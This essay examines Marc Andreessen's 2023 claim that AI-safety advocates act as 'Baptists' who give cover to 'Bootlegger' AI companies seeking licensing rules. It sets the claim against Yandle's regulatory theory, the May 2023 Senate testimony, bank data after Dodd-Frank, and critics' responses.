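# Marc Andreessen's "Baptists and Bootleggers" Argument Against AI Safety Advocates

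## The economic theory and the licensing proposals of May 2023

Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist who created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. In June 2023, he published a 7,000-word essay praising AI (Shin, 2023). In it, he claimed that people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, whom he called "Baptists", were giving cover to the heads of large AI companies, the "Bootleggers", who wanted government rules that would shut out their competitors.

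Both labels come from the economist Bruce Yandle, who coined them forty years earlier to explain why costly regulations pass and then survive.

### Yandle's theory of regulation

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle's 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*, started from a puzzle he had met in government. In 1976 he had joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review rules proposed by agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Many regulations of the time seemed needlessly expensive. Petrochemical plants, for instance, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same pollution control at much lower cost. Yandle had assumed that the regulators just needed lessons in economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit, and some of the industries that bore the costs were afraid that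 the economists would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

Yandle stopped assuming that regulators try to minimize society's costs and proposed that they minimize their own. A simple rule that treats everyone alike leaves few decisions to get wrong and is easy to enforce, and a regulator who takes account of the industries in a legislator's district avoids trouble with that legislator. Industry and labour want protection from competition and from technological change that threatens profits and jobs. A carefully drafted regulation can give them this protection while the public believes that it serves only the public interest.

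Yandle's illustration was the Sunday closing law, which shut bars and liquor stores for one day a week. Baptists lobbied for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because on Sundays they had no legal competitors. "Both parties gain", Yandle wrote, and the regulators are content too, since a rule that closes every bar is easy to administer. The losers are the bartenders, whose Sunday trade passes to the Bootleggers. (Andreessen's own retelling, according to Fortune (2023), used national Prohibition instead, which makes the Bootleggers' gain larger and leaves the logic alone.)

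In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting social regulation comes about when "it is demanded by both of two distinctly different groups". Baptists make the moral case loudly and in public, while bootleggers stay in the background and "grease the political machinery with some of their expected proceeds". Politicians need both the money and a reason that voters can respect. Yandle presented this as a footnote to existing work on regulatory capture, where a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it governs. The economist George Stigler had tried to predict which interest groups would capture a regulator, and Yandle added an explanation of how arguments about the public good help them do it.

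The Baptists also help the Bootleggers after the law passes. Having fought for it on principle, they make sure officials enforce it, so the Bootleggers don't have to pay to have their market policed.

The two groups disagree over the details of regulation. A Baptist might well favour a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but a Bootlegger never would, because "Bootleggers want to limit competition, not intake". The details of a rule are therefore the place to look for Bootleggers, and Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act. The statute required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Under a plain limit on emissions, a new plant could have switched to the cleaner coal of the western states. Because new plants had to buy scrubbers anyway, clean coal lost much of its advantage, and the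 high-sulphur mines of the eastern states kept their customers. Groups tied to those mines celebrated the statute, and so did most environmental groups.

Yandle listed several clues that a coalition of this kind is at work:

- rules that prescribe a technology or specification instead of a result, which favour whoever already uses that technology or holds the patent on it;
- requirements that are stricter for new or expanding plants than for existing ones;
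- grandfather clauses, which exempt firms already in the market;
- performance reviews that only newcomers have to pass.

A simple restriction on output can also raise a company's profits without any of these. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules closed much of the federal forest in the Pacific Northwest, more than five million acres, to logging in order to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with forests of its own, had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres. But lumber became scarce and its price rose sharply, so the company could charge more for what it still cut. According to the 1992 Wall Street Journal story that Yandle quoted, Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter, up 81% on the year before. It also employed wildlife biologists to look for more owl habitat outside its own timberland.

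The earnings do not separate the effect of the owls from other influences on lumber prices that year, and a company can profit from a rule without having lobbied for it. The biologists are better evidence of intent. Neither shows whether the owl needed protecting, because Weyerhaeuser's profits would have been the same whether the bird was near extinction or thriving.

The theory explains why rules pass and why they last, since reform is hard when the Baptists and the Bootleggers vote together. It does not establish whether the harm is real. Yandle himself separated these questions when he criticised the 1997 Kyoto protocol on climate change. He complained that it would move carbon emissions around the world without reducing the total, and he addressed this complaint to "global-warming believers and nonbelievers alike". The theory does justify treating a company's warnings about a danger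 as weaker evidence than the same warnings from somebody with nothing to gain, if the company would profit from a rule whether or not the danger exists.

Yandle also found a complication in the Kyoto case that matters for AI. In the older stories the Bootleggers kept quiet and let others make the moral case, but now they appeared in what he called "Baptist costumes". Corn growers who wanted to save a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, began celebrating Earth Day and praising ethanol's effect on global warming. An observer could no longer tell the two groups apart by what they said.

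### What the companies asked for

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on AI. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush text published the same day, Senator Dick Durbin told the witnesses that he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He was presumably thinking mostly of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In his opening statement Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for AI models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also proposed safety tests, such as checking whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and audits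 by independent experts. Fortune (2025) judged his testimony to Congress two years later to be "worlds away" from this.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need a licensing scheme. He had in mind models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He offered Senator Jon Ossoff two ways to set the threshold. The easy way was to use the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman described a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't", which is what Andreessen would soon accuse him of wanting.

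Another witness, Gary Marcus, warned more bluntly of regulatory capture, in which "we just keep out the little players" while nothing else really changes. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, supported a new agency to regulate AI, and he raised this concern three weeks before Andreessen's essay.

Some of the testimony does not fit the Bootlegger role well. Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI, though the company had outside investors, including Microsoft. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. Asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she replied, "I don't think so". Large, established companies therefore did not all want the same rule. On the other hand, when Senator Cory Booker raised the concentration of the industry in a few companies,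 Altman saw benefits as well as dangers in it, since a small number of leading developers would be easier to watch. A person worried about safety could reasonably believe this, but it also suited Altman's interests as the head of a leading developer.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful future systems, referring to the international agency that inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would inspect, audit and, where necessary, restrict any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would concentrate on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. They wrote that companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" should be free of "burdensome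 mechanisms like licenses or audits".

In the same text, the three suggested that leading developers might collectively agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. An economist of Yandle's school would notice this idea sooner than the licences, because such an agreement between competing firms looks much like a restriction on output. It is also roughly what someone who truly feared losing control of the technology would propose, so Yandle's clues cannot distinguish self-interest from sincere fear here.

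Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, backed the licensing proposal in Altman's testimony. "[W]e endorse that call", it wrote in *Governing AI* (2023), which also supported a new regulator to run the scheme. Applicants would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, let internal and external experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards. Microsoft went further than Altman by also asking for licences for the data centres that run such models. It offered to help governments decide which models the rules should cover. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) noted at once that some people feared regulatory capture.

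Measured against Yandle's list, these proposals look fairly innocent except at the licensing threshold. None of them had a grandfather clause, the leading companies would have needed licences themselves, and the exemptions went to small developers, whereas such rules usually spare established firms. But a start-up could grow freely only until its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's, and would then need the government's permission to continue. A large company can afford tests, audits and lawyers far more easily than a start-up can.

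Microsoft's proposal to license data centres is the closest parallel to the scrubber requirement. The company had built the Iowa supercomputer, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, on which OpenAI developed its GPT models, and it sold access to those models through its own cloud service. A rule requiring every powerful model to run in a licensed data centre would therefore cover a market in which Microsoft was already a major supplier. It would also place a heavy burden on open-source models above the threshold, since anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Microsoft did say that developers could build and license their own facilities, and that they would still have several vendors to choose from. The effect would have largely depended on how high the threshold was and how much compliance cost, and nobody had specified either in May 2023.

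On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman and the heads of two rival developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists who had won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, "but notably not Meta", according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*.

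Yandle's theory concerns joint support for a particular regulation, and the statement proposes no agency, licence or threshold. A scientist could sign it and oppose everything that Altman and Microsoft had proposed. The list of signatures resembles Yandle's coalition because company heads and academics openly made the same moral appeal, but the theory applies to them only if the statement is read together with the licensing plans of the previous two weeks, as Andreessen read it. SiliconANGLE (2023) was reporting on his essay by 6 June, one week after the statement.

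## What Andreessen argued in the essay and the manifesto

The passage on Baptists and Bootleggers is a small part of Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). It comes after a long list of AI's expected benefits, such as a patient tutor for every child, and before his answers to five common fears about the technology. A few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, the technology writer Ben Thompson asked him why he had written the essay. Andreessen answered that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and that he couldn't let the demands for new laws go unopposed.

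### The argument step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. The public is in a moral panic about AI, as it once was about electric lighting, cars and radio. A panic may start from a legitimate concern, but it inflates that concern until serious problems become harder to confront.
2. Various people are using the panic to demand restrictions, regulations and laws, and all of them present themselves as champions of the public good.
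3. The people in such reform movements are either Baptists or Bootleggers. AI's Baptists sincerely believe in an existential risk. Its Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source AI.
4. The Bootleggers win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.
5. The drive to regulate AI is therefore heading for a cartel, and this is so "even when the Baptists are right".

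In the fourth step, Andreessen wrote without qualification that Bootleggers win, but in the next sentence he wrote that they "often" get what they want. If they don't always win, one has to examine the particular rule before predicting a cartel. The third step is also too simple, since the head of an AI company can both believe in the danger and profit from the rule. Andreessen did let the categories overlap, but mainly to suggest that paid safety researchers are Bootleggers too.

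The last step of the argument is the least supported. If the Baptists are right that AI could kill everyone, preventing that might justify accepting a cartel. Whether regulation is a mistake then depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the rules would help, and neither can be determined by identifying who profits. Andreessen conceded something close to this when he wrote that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives" and promised to consider the arguments on their merits.

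### The case on the merits

He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that evolution prepared animals and people to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

Thompson pressed him on this in their Stratechery interview with the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment in which a very capable AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. A badly chosen goal would be enough to make such an AI dangerous, even if it had no instinct for conquest. Andreessen replied that the scenario was self-contradictory, because an AI clever enough to evade every human control would not be so stupid as to care only about paperclips. He added that chatbots were already good at moral reasoning.

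Thompson noticed that Andreessen was also separating intelligence from motivation, since he expected machines to become extremely intelligent without acquiring a will of their own. That is hard to reconcile with his reply that great intelligence brings sensible goals. If it does, advanced AI will have goals, and if it doesn't, a brilliant machine could have a foolish one. Skill at discussing morality doesn't settle whether a machine's goals are sensible, because a system can argue well about a principle without acting on it.

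Andreessen also objected that the fear is unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. When Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen suggested an AI that built its own chip plants or hired a hitman to kill him. Those events would be observable, but only once the danger had arrived, so they could hardly serve as the early warning he wanted from the other side. In the essay, he then returned to motives, suggesting that some worried inventors were really advertising the importance of their work and that AI risk had become a cult.

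He also dismissed the fears about harmful speech, unemployment and inequality. On inequality, he argued that AI companies would cut their prices to reach the largest possible market, and that their customers would end up with most of the value, "assuming they have to function in a free market". This answer depends on the Bootlegger argument, because a cartel would remove the free market it assumes.

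Andreessen agreed that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. He thought existing law already prohibited every misuse anyone had proposed, and that governments should use AI to defend against any misuse the law failed to prevent. He thought restricting the technology itself was hopeless because AI is "math and code", which is much easier to obtain than plutonium, and stopping its spread would take a world government watching every computer.

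He was less absolute about hardware when he spoke to Thompson. He acknowledged that advanced chips depend on a supply chain that governments can restrict, and said "fair enough" if export controls could keep China five years behind, though he doubted they would hold for long. This concession is relevant to the May 2023 proposals because a threshold based on computing power would rely on the same scarce hardware and would not require anyone to police mathematics.

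### The policy plan

Andreessen proposed that big AI companies should be free to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can" but get no protection from competitors. Start-ups should have the same freedom and no government help, and open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments should work with companies to use AI against its own misuse and against disease, malnutrition and climate problems. He also argued that the United States and its allies should pursue "absolute global dominance" in AI, because he considered the greatest risk to be that China would achieve it first.

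Freedom for open-source AI seems to conflict with the aim of beating China, since China can download an open-source model as easily as anyone else. When Thompson raised this, Andreessen answered that Chinese espionage was so good that Beijing probably received "nightly updates" from the American laboratories anyway. If so, secrecy protects very little. But he offered this as an assumption, and better laboratory security would weaken the case for releasing models openly.

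Andreessen presented the plan as a defence against the big companies, but it would also free them from the tests, audits and licences that Altman and Microsoft had proposed. It would hurt a company that wanted a cartel but greatly benefit one that only wanted to avoid regulation.

### How this differs from Yandle

Andreessen credited the theory to "economists" and did not name Yandle. His example, Prohibition, fits AI licensing rather badly, because bootleggers sold an illegal product, whereas a licensed AI company would sell legally, with fewer rivals. Yandle gave a closer parallel from medicine, where consumer groups that defend slow, cautious drug approval also help the large manufacturers whose drugs are already on the market. An outright ban on AI development, which Andreessen said some Baptists wanted, would leave the chief executives with nothing to sell.

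Andreessen's larger change was to turn the Baptists into dupes. In Yandle's story about Sunday closing laws, both sides get what they want because the bars do close. A Baptist who knew about the Bootleggers' profits might reasonably support the law anyway. Andreessen's Baptists get nothing and are "left wondering" where their reform went wrong.

Yandle's theory allows that Baptists can be cheated. He remarked that, in some cases, lovers of clean air had no reason to celebrate the scrubber rule. But he based that judgment on what the rule required, and did not assume that reformers usually end up cheated. He also built on the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that no interest group can have its way entirely, since regulators must balance competing demands and so serve at least part of the public interest. Yandle also did not think the Bootleggers' victories were permanent. He ended his 1983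 article by observing that after a century or more of agitation "the saloon is still with us", and usually open on Sundays.

In a 2014 book, Yandle and the economist Adam Smith described several strategies the two groups use, according to a 2017 review by Brian Sloboda. In a covert strategy, a Bootlegger lobbies in the language of a Baptist. In a cooperative one, both groups openly pursue a common cause, as large insurers and health-care activists did in supporting the Affordable Care Act. Andreessen treated the AI coalition as a deception throughout, although the public appeals of May 2023 could also fit open cooperation.

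### The Dodd-Frank example

Andreessen gave one modern example to support his claim that Bootleggers win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he wrote, Baptists wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", or too large for the government to safely let them collapse. He said the big banks co-opted the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, and were now "much, much larger".

He was right in dollar terms. The table compares the assets of the four largest US banks at the end of September 2008 with their assets in mid-2023, when the essay appeared. The 2008 figures come from American Banker's *Bank and Thrift Holding Companies with the Most Assets* (2009), and the 2023 figures come from its *20 largest banks and thrifts by assets*.

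| Bank | September 2008 | Mid-2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $2.25 trillion | $3.87 trillion | +72% |
| Citigroup | $2.05 trillion | $2.42 trillion | +18% |
| Bank of America | $1.84 trillion | $3.12 trillion | +70% |
| Wells Fargo | $0.62 trillion | $1.88 trillion | +201% |
| All four | $6.76 trillion | $11.29 trillion | +67% |

Part of this growth came from rescues during the crisis. Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, which had $812 billion of assets in June 2008, according to American Banker. The four banks grew by about half in fifteen years if Wachovia is included in the starting total.

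The economy grew faster than the four banks' assets. US gross domestic product was a little under $15 trillion in 2008 and between $27 trillion and $28 trillion in 2023, so their assets fell from roughly 46% of GDP to roughly 41%. With Goldman Sachs included, the five banks' assets rose from 43% of GDP in 2007 to 56% by early 2012, soon after the Act passed, according to ThinkAdvisor's *‘Too Big to Fail’ Banks Bigger Than Before Crisis* (2012). By mid-2023 their share had fallen to about 47%, still somewhat above its pre-crisis level.

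Most of the concentration in American banking also came before the Act. The Economic Policy Institute's *Economic Snapshot for September 9, 2009* (2009) put the four banks' share of all US bank assets at 27% in late 2002 and nearly half by mid-2009. In *The big four banks*, Baily, Bekker and Holmes (2015) traced the rapid growth before the crisis to deregulation in the 1990s, which let banks expand across state lines and into new services. During the crisis, the government pushed failing firms into mergers with stronger ones. JPMorgan took over Bear Stearns, and Bank of America took over Merrill Lynch. Baily and colleagues calculated that the four banks' assets grew by 14.8% a year from 2003 to 2008 but by only 1.8% a year from 2009 to 2014. The banks' share of the industry fell from 52.5% in 2008 to 51.2% in 2014.

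The Act placed heavier burdens on large banks than on small ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or “Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* (2018) explains that every bank with more than $50 billion in assets came under stricter supervision, a threshold that Congress raised to $250 billion in 2018. A few of the largest must also meet extra capital requirements under an international agreement, Basel III. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. CNN (2017) reported that big banks had raised more than $1.5 trillion of it since the crisis. These rules tend to do the opposite of what Yandle listed as clues to a Bootlegger's rule, which were exemptions for established firms and tougher standards for newcomers.

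The big banks also didn't behave like Bootleggers while Congress was writing the law. Yandle's Bootlegger wants the law to pass, but the banks lobbied against much of it, including its limits on trading for their own profit. "Co-opted" may still be a fair word for the result when a bank uses its influence over legislators to weaken a bill it dislikes.

Andreessen has better support for the general idea that regulation favours large firms. In late 2023 JPMorgan's president, Daniel Pinto, predicted that tougher rules would lead to more mergers among large banks, as S&P Global Market Intelligence (2023) reported. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics believe the reforms made the "too big to fail" problem worse. If these critics are right, a rule can entrench the leading firms even when those firms opposed it, which is a more plausible worry about AI licensing than a plot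 by chief executives.

The example shows that the largest banks grew in dollar terms after a reform meant to end "too big to fail." It gives little reason to think that the Act caused their growth, and size alone doesn't show whether the reform worked. The Congressional Research Service points out that only the failure of a large bank would test that.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Four months later, on 16 October 2023, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long series of short declarations about growth, markets, energy and AI, most of which begin "We believe". He did not use the words "Baptist" or "Bootlegger" in it, or discuss AI licensing or the companies that had asked for it.

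Andreessen attacked slowing AI down more harshly in the manifesto than in the essay. He argued that AI could save people from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Anyone who wants to slow AI should count the deaths that delay might cause, but Andreessen counted only the lives that AI would save. Someone who expects AI to kill people could use the same reasoning to conclude that slowing it would save lives. Both conclusions rest on forecasts about systems that don't yet exist, and in the June essay Andreessen had dismissed the other side's forecasts as untestable speculation.

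Andreessen then listed his enemies, which he described as "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He described a six-decade campaign of demoralization against technology, under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He singled out the precautionary principle, the policy of holding back a technology until someone shows it is safe, and called it "deeply immoral" because it had stopped the spread of nuclear power.

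Only one line of the manifesto still mentions regulatory capture. It lists "corruption, regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" as an enemy, alongside stagnation, bureaucracy and central planning. Elsewhere, Andreessen asserted that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. He also complained of decaying institutions that are "frantically trying to justify their ongoing funding", which recalls the essay's charge against paid safety researchers. He did not connect these institutions with any company that wanted protection from competitors.

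Unlike the manifesto, the essay offered a causal account of AI regulation, with identifiable beneficiaries and a predicted result, that readers could check against bank assets or the text of a licensing proposal. In June, Andreessen allowed, at least for the sake of argument, that the Baptists might be right and would still end up serving the Bootleggers. By October, he had listed existential risk among "zombie ideas" and attributed belief in such ideas to resentment. He now blamed bad ideas for the demand for regulation, so he no longer had to explain why the leading AI companies would ask for it. His firm, a16z, still kept the earlier argument in circulation, and in 2026 it reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast conversation about the essay.

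Some readers welcomed the manifesto. James Pethokoukis, who had just published a book in favour of technological progress, wrote in his introduction to Faster, Please's *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with. Another admirer, Max Olson, said in a comment displayed on Andreessen's page that it was very close to his own beliefs, and wondered whether the ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status".

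## What safety writers and other critics replied

Several of Andreessen's critics shared his enthusiasm for AI and objected mostly to how he had treated the people who worry about it. A week after his essay appeared, Christoph Janz, a venture capitalist whose firm funds AI start-ups, wrote in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* that he agreed "100%" with Andreessen's list of benefits.

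### Motives and the danger

Janz complained that the essay was full of ad hominem arguments. He wanted a good answer to the worry that a powerful AI's goals might not match ours, but found Andreessen psychoanalysing the people who worry about it. Janz doesn't fit the Bootlegger theory well. He invests in the kind of company that a licensing cartel would shut out, so he has much the same financial reason as Andreessen to play down the danger, but he took it seriously.

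Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, wrote in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay that he saw no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone. But he thought Andreessen had failed to answer the question in his own heading, "Will AI Kill Us All?", because telling people they are in a cult does not answer it.

Both critics slightly understated how much Andreessen had argued. Janz wrote that Andreessen's sentence about AI having no goals was all he had to say on the issue itself, and Jacobs wrote that Andreessen "just called names". But Andreessen also argued from evolution and challenged the believers to name a testable hypothesis.

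The best defence of Andreessen's interest in motives is that most people can't assess AI risk for themselves. A senator who hears a warning from Sam Altman must decide how far to trust him, and that depends on how much more likely Altman is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. If a chief executive would give the warning 90% of the time in either case, hearing it should neither raise nor lower the senator's estimate of the danger. But this reasoning applies only to people who stand to gain from the warning, so it is hard to use against Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Andreessen's essay linked to the news of his departure.

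Some safety writers looked for a kinder explanation of the essay's tone. They guessed that Andreessen thinks public debate can only push society towards more or less progress in every field at once, from housing to energy to AI. On this view, a narrow rule against the worst danger would be ideal but could never survive politics, and the rule that passed would favour insiders and hold back useful products without preventing a disaster. Anyone who believes this has a reason to resist all talk of extinction, however careful. These writers partly agreed, since they also wanted more building and fewer permits in most of the economy. But they pointed out that Covid advice slowly became more precise about masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors because some people kept insisting on the details.

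This is itself a guess about motives, though the essay gives it some support. Andreessen claimed that in social media moderation the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He argued that once a rule against even the worst content exists, agencies and activists demand ever more censorship, and he saw the same thing happening with AI. If he is right, licensing for the most dangerous models could spread to ordinary ones, and Altman's promise to exempt small developers would offer them little protection. This is a better argument against licensing than the one about Bootleggers, because it doesn't require anybody to be corrupt.

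Jacobs answered it with a Latin maxim, *abusus non tollit usum*, meaning that abuse of a thing does not rule out its proper use. Otherwise, he added, "we could have no laws at all". Thresholds can also be loosened, as Congress later did with the Dodd-Frank Act's threshold for strict bank supervision, so expansion is a risk to guard against but is not inevitable.

### Who counts as a Bootlegger

Andreessen defined Bootleggers as opportunists who profit from rules that "insulate them from competitors". In the next paragraph, he stretched the word to cover people whom universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay to attack AI, writing that anyone with a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger. Most of these people don't meet his own definition, let alone Yandle's, because a licensing scheme for AI companies doesn't protect, for example, a philosopher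 from competing philosophers. Yandle also did not count Baptist ministers as Bootleggers, although they drew salaries.

Jacobs followed one of the links that Andreessen gave as evidence that people are paid to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project in which researchers who already worked there had looked into AI's possible benefits and dangers, and found many benefits and some causes for concern. Jacobs called Andreessen's description of this work a lie. Carelessness could explain it just as well, but either way the example doesn't support Andreessen's charge.

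A salary is still an interest, and it can bias safety researchers. But they get paid whether or not Congress acts, while a Bootlegger profits when the law passes. A law that really made AI safe might leave researchers with less to do. The clearest exception is anyone who sells safety tests or audits. Altman's proposals included audits by independent experts, which would have created a market for auditors. An auditor who lobbied for that rule, and for a short list of approved auditors, would be a Bootlegger in almost exactly Yandle's sense.

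Andreessen also assumed that AI safety experts believe what they do because they are paid to. He wrote that they "are paid to be doomers", but someone who already thinks AI could kill everyone has an obvious reason to look for a job working on the problem. Consistently discounting what people say about the subject they are paid to work on would also mean discounting what cancer specialists say about cancer and the reassurances of every engineer employed by an AI company.

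There is a fairer version of the worry about funding. People who conclude that the risk is small will tend to leave the field or never enter it, so those who remain will be more worried than an equally well-informed group chosen at random. The problem gets worse if a few rich donors who already believe in the danger fund much of the work, because a researcher with reassuring results might then reasonably fear for the next grant. Andreessen did mention the movement's wealthy donors, who until recently had included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Both effects can occur without anyone being dishonest, and they are a good reason to give more attention to safety researchers' arguments, and to worried people who earn their living elsewhere, than to the number of safety researchers who are worried.

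The charge that AI risk has become a cult has similar problems. Andreessen took Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and inserted AI terms in brackets. The definition ends with believers receiving their reward in a purified world. That does not fit well with an expectation that everyone will die, so he added that the believers would at least be "acknowledged to have been correct all along". The belief in a total transformation fits Andreessen's own views better. He wrote that if machines replaced all human labour, the result would be "a material utopia" beyond anything Adam Smith or Karl Marx had dared to dream of.

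Andreessen also warned that cults can turn violent, and complained that believers in AI risk were already calling for airstrikes on data centres. He was referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who had proposed that governments enforce a worldwide halt on large training runs, by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary. The policy is extreme, but states would carry it out, not individuals. Jacobs objected that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI".

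A close community can make doubt difficult, especially when a person's friends, colleagues and funders all share one belief. The natural check is to ask whether outsiders agree. Andreessen ruled this out by writing that the cult had "pulled in" some real industry experts. If outside agreement is only proof of the cult's spread, no evidence could count against his charge, which is the same fault he found with the believers' position.

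### Andreessen's own interests

If a salary from a think tank can make someone a Bootlegger, Andreessen's income deserves the same attention. His firm, a16z, invests in AI start-ups, and he argued that the government should leave such companies alone. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) links to his post announcing an investment in Cognition, which makes AI tools for programmers. The firm also backs Databricks and Fivetran, whose software helps businesses collect and analyse large amounts of data.

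Andreessen has sat on the board of Meta since June 2008 and belongs to its Risk & Strategy Committee, according to Meta's *Leadership and Governance*. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* lists him among the twelve nominees for the board. The California Secretary of State's *Publicly Traded Corporate Disclosure Statement* lists his pay as a director as $375,256. The figure is apparently for 2024, since the statement shows almost no pay for directors who joined that December.

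Andreessen's seat on Meta's board matters more than the pay he gets for it. In July 2023, a month after the essay, Meta released Llama 2, a language model that almost anyone could download and modify. Licensing rules that covered open models would have hurt Meta's strategy of releasing them, and Andreessen wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. But Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and could afford a licence far more easily than a start-up could. His interests therefore conflict on licensing, although they all favour light regulation.

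In *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism*, the journalist Robert Wright (2024) mocked the idea that everything will turn out well so long as the government doesn't tax billionaires or burden "the kinds of companies Andreessen invests in". His more useful criticism was of Andreessen's evidence. Andreessen had dismissed the fear of outsourcing in the 2000s, arguing that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Wright objected that people had feared jobs would move from rich countries to poor ones, and that a global total cannot show whether American workers lost out. He added that outsourcing and automation did hurt many of them.

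Wright found a similar mistake in late 2025, in NonZero Newsletter's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* On a podcast, Andreessen had raised the worry that a few companies or governments might control everything through AI, but he considered it largely answered because AI already had about 600 million users and was therefore "hyperdemocratizing". Wright replied that the owners of AI would get their power from mass adoption, because it would let them quietly steer what hundreds of millions of people buy and believe.

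The slip is odd because Andreessen had warned of an AI cartel two years earlier. Wright presumed that the 600 million were users of ChatGPT. If so, Andreessen was citing one leading company's success as evidence that power was not concentrating. A cartel can have a billion customers, and Andreessen's essay had not objected to cartels on the grounds that they would have too few.

Wright doubted that Andreessen was being consciously dishonest. He preferred Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. This account of bias, which also applies to safety researchers, is better than the essay's because it allows a person to be both sincere and self-interested.

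Other critics examined the firm's record. The technology newsletter Disconnect described a16z as one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency and said AI was the new story Andreessen needed after that market collapsed. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments for The Midas Project, a group critical of a16z. One of the companies, Doublespeed, received $1 million and runs thousands of fake social media accounts to make AI-generated advertising look like the work of real people. Johnston argued that lax rules would benefit a16z financially. He chose the most notorious cases, so they reveal little about the portfolio as a whole, but stricter rules on deception could plainly hurt a company like Doublespeed.

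The firm's ties to government and to competing companies have also drawn attention. Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that his firm has billions at stake in decisions the board helps to shape, and that his financial disclosure remains sealed. In August 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) described a Justice Department investigation into whether the firm's partners improperly sit on the boards of competing AI companies. Co-founder Ben Horowitz is a director of Databricks, and partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran. A 1914 law forbids one person to serve as a director of two competing corporations. The department had not reached a decision and might drop the case.

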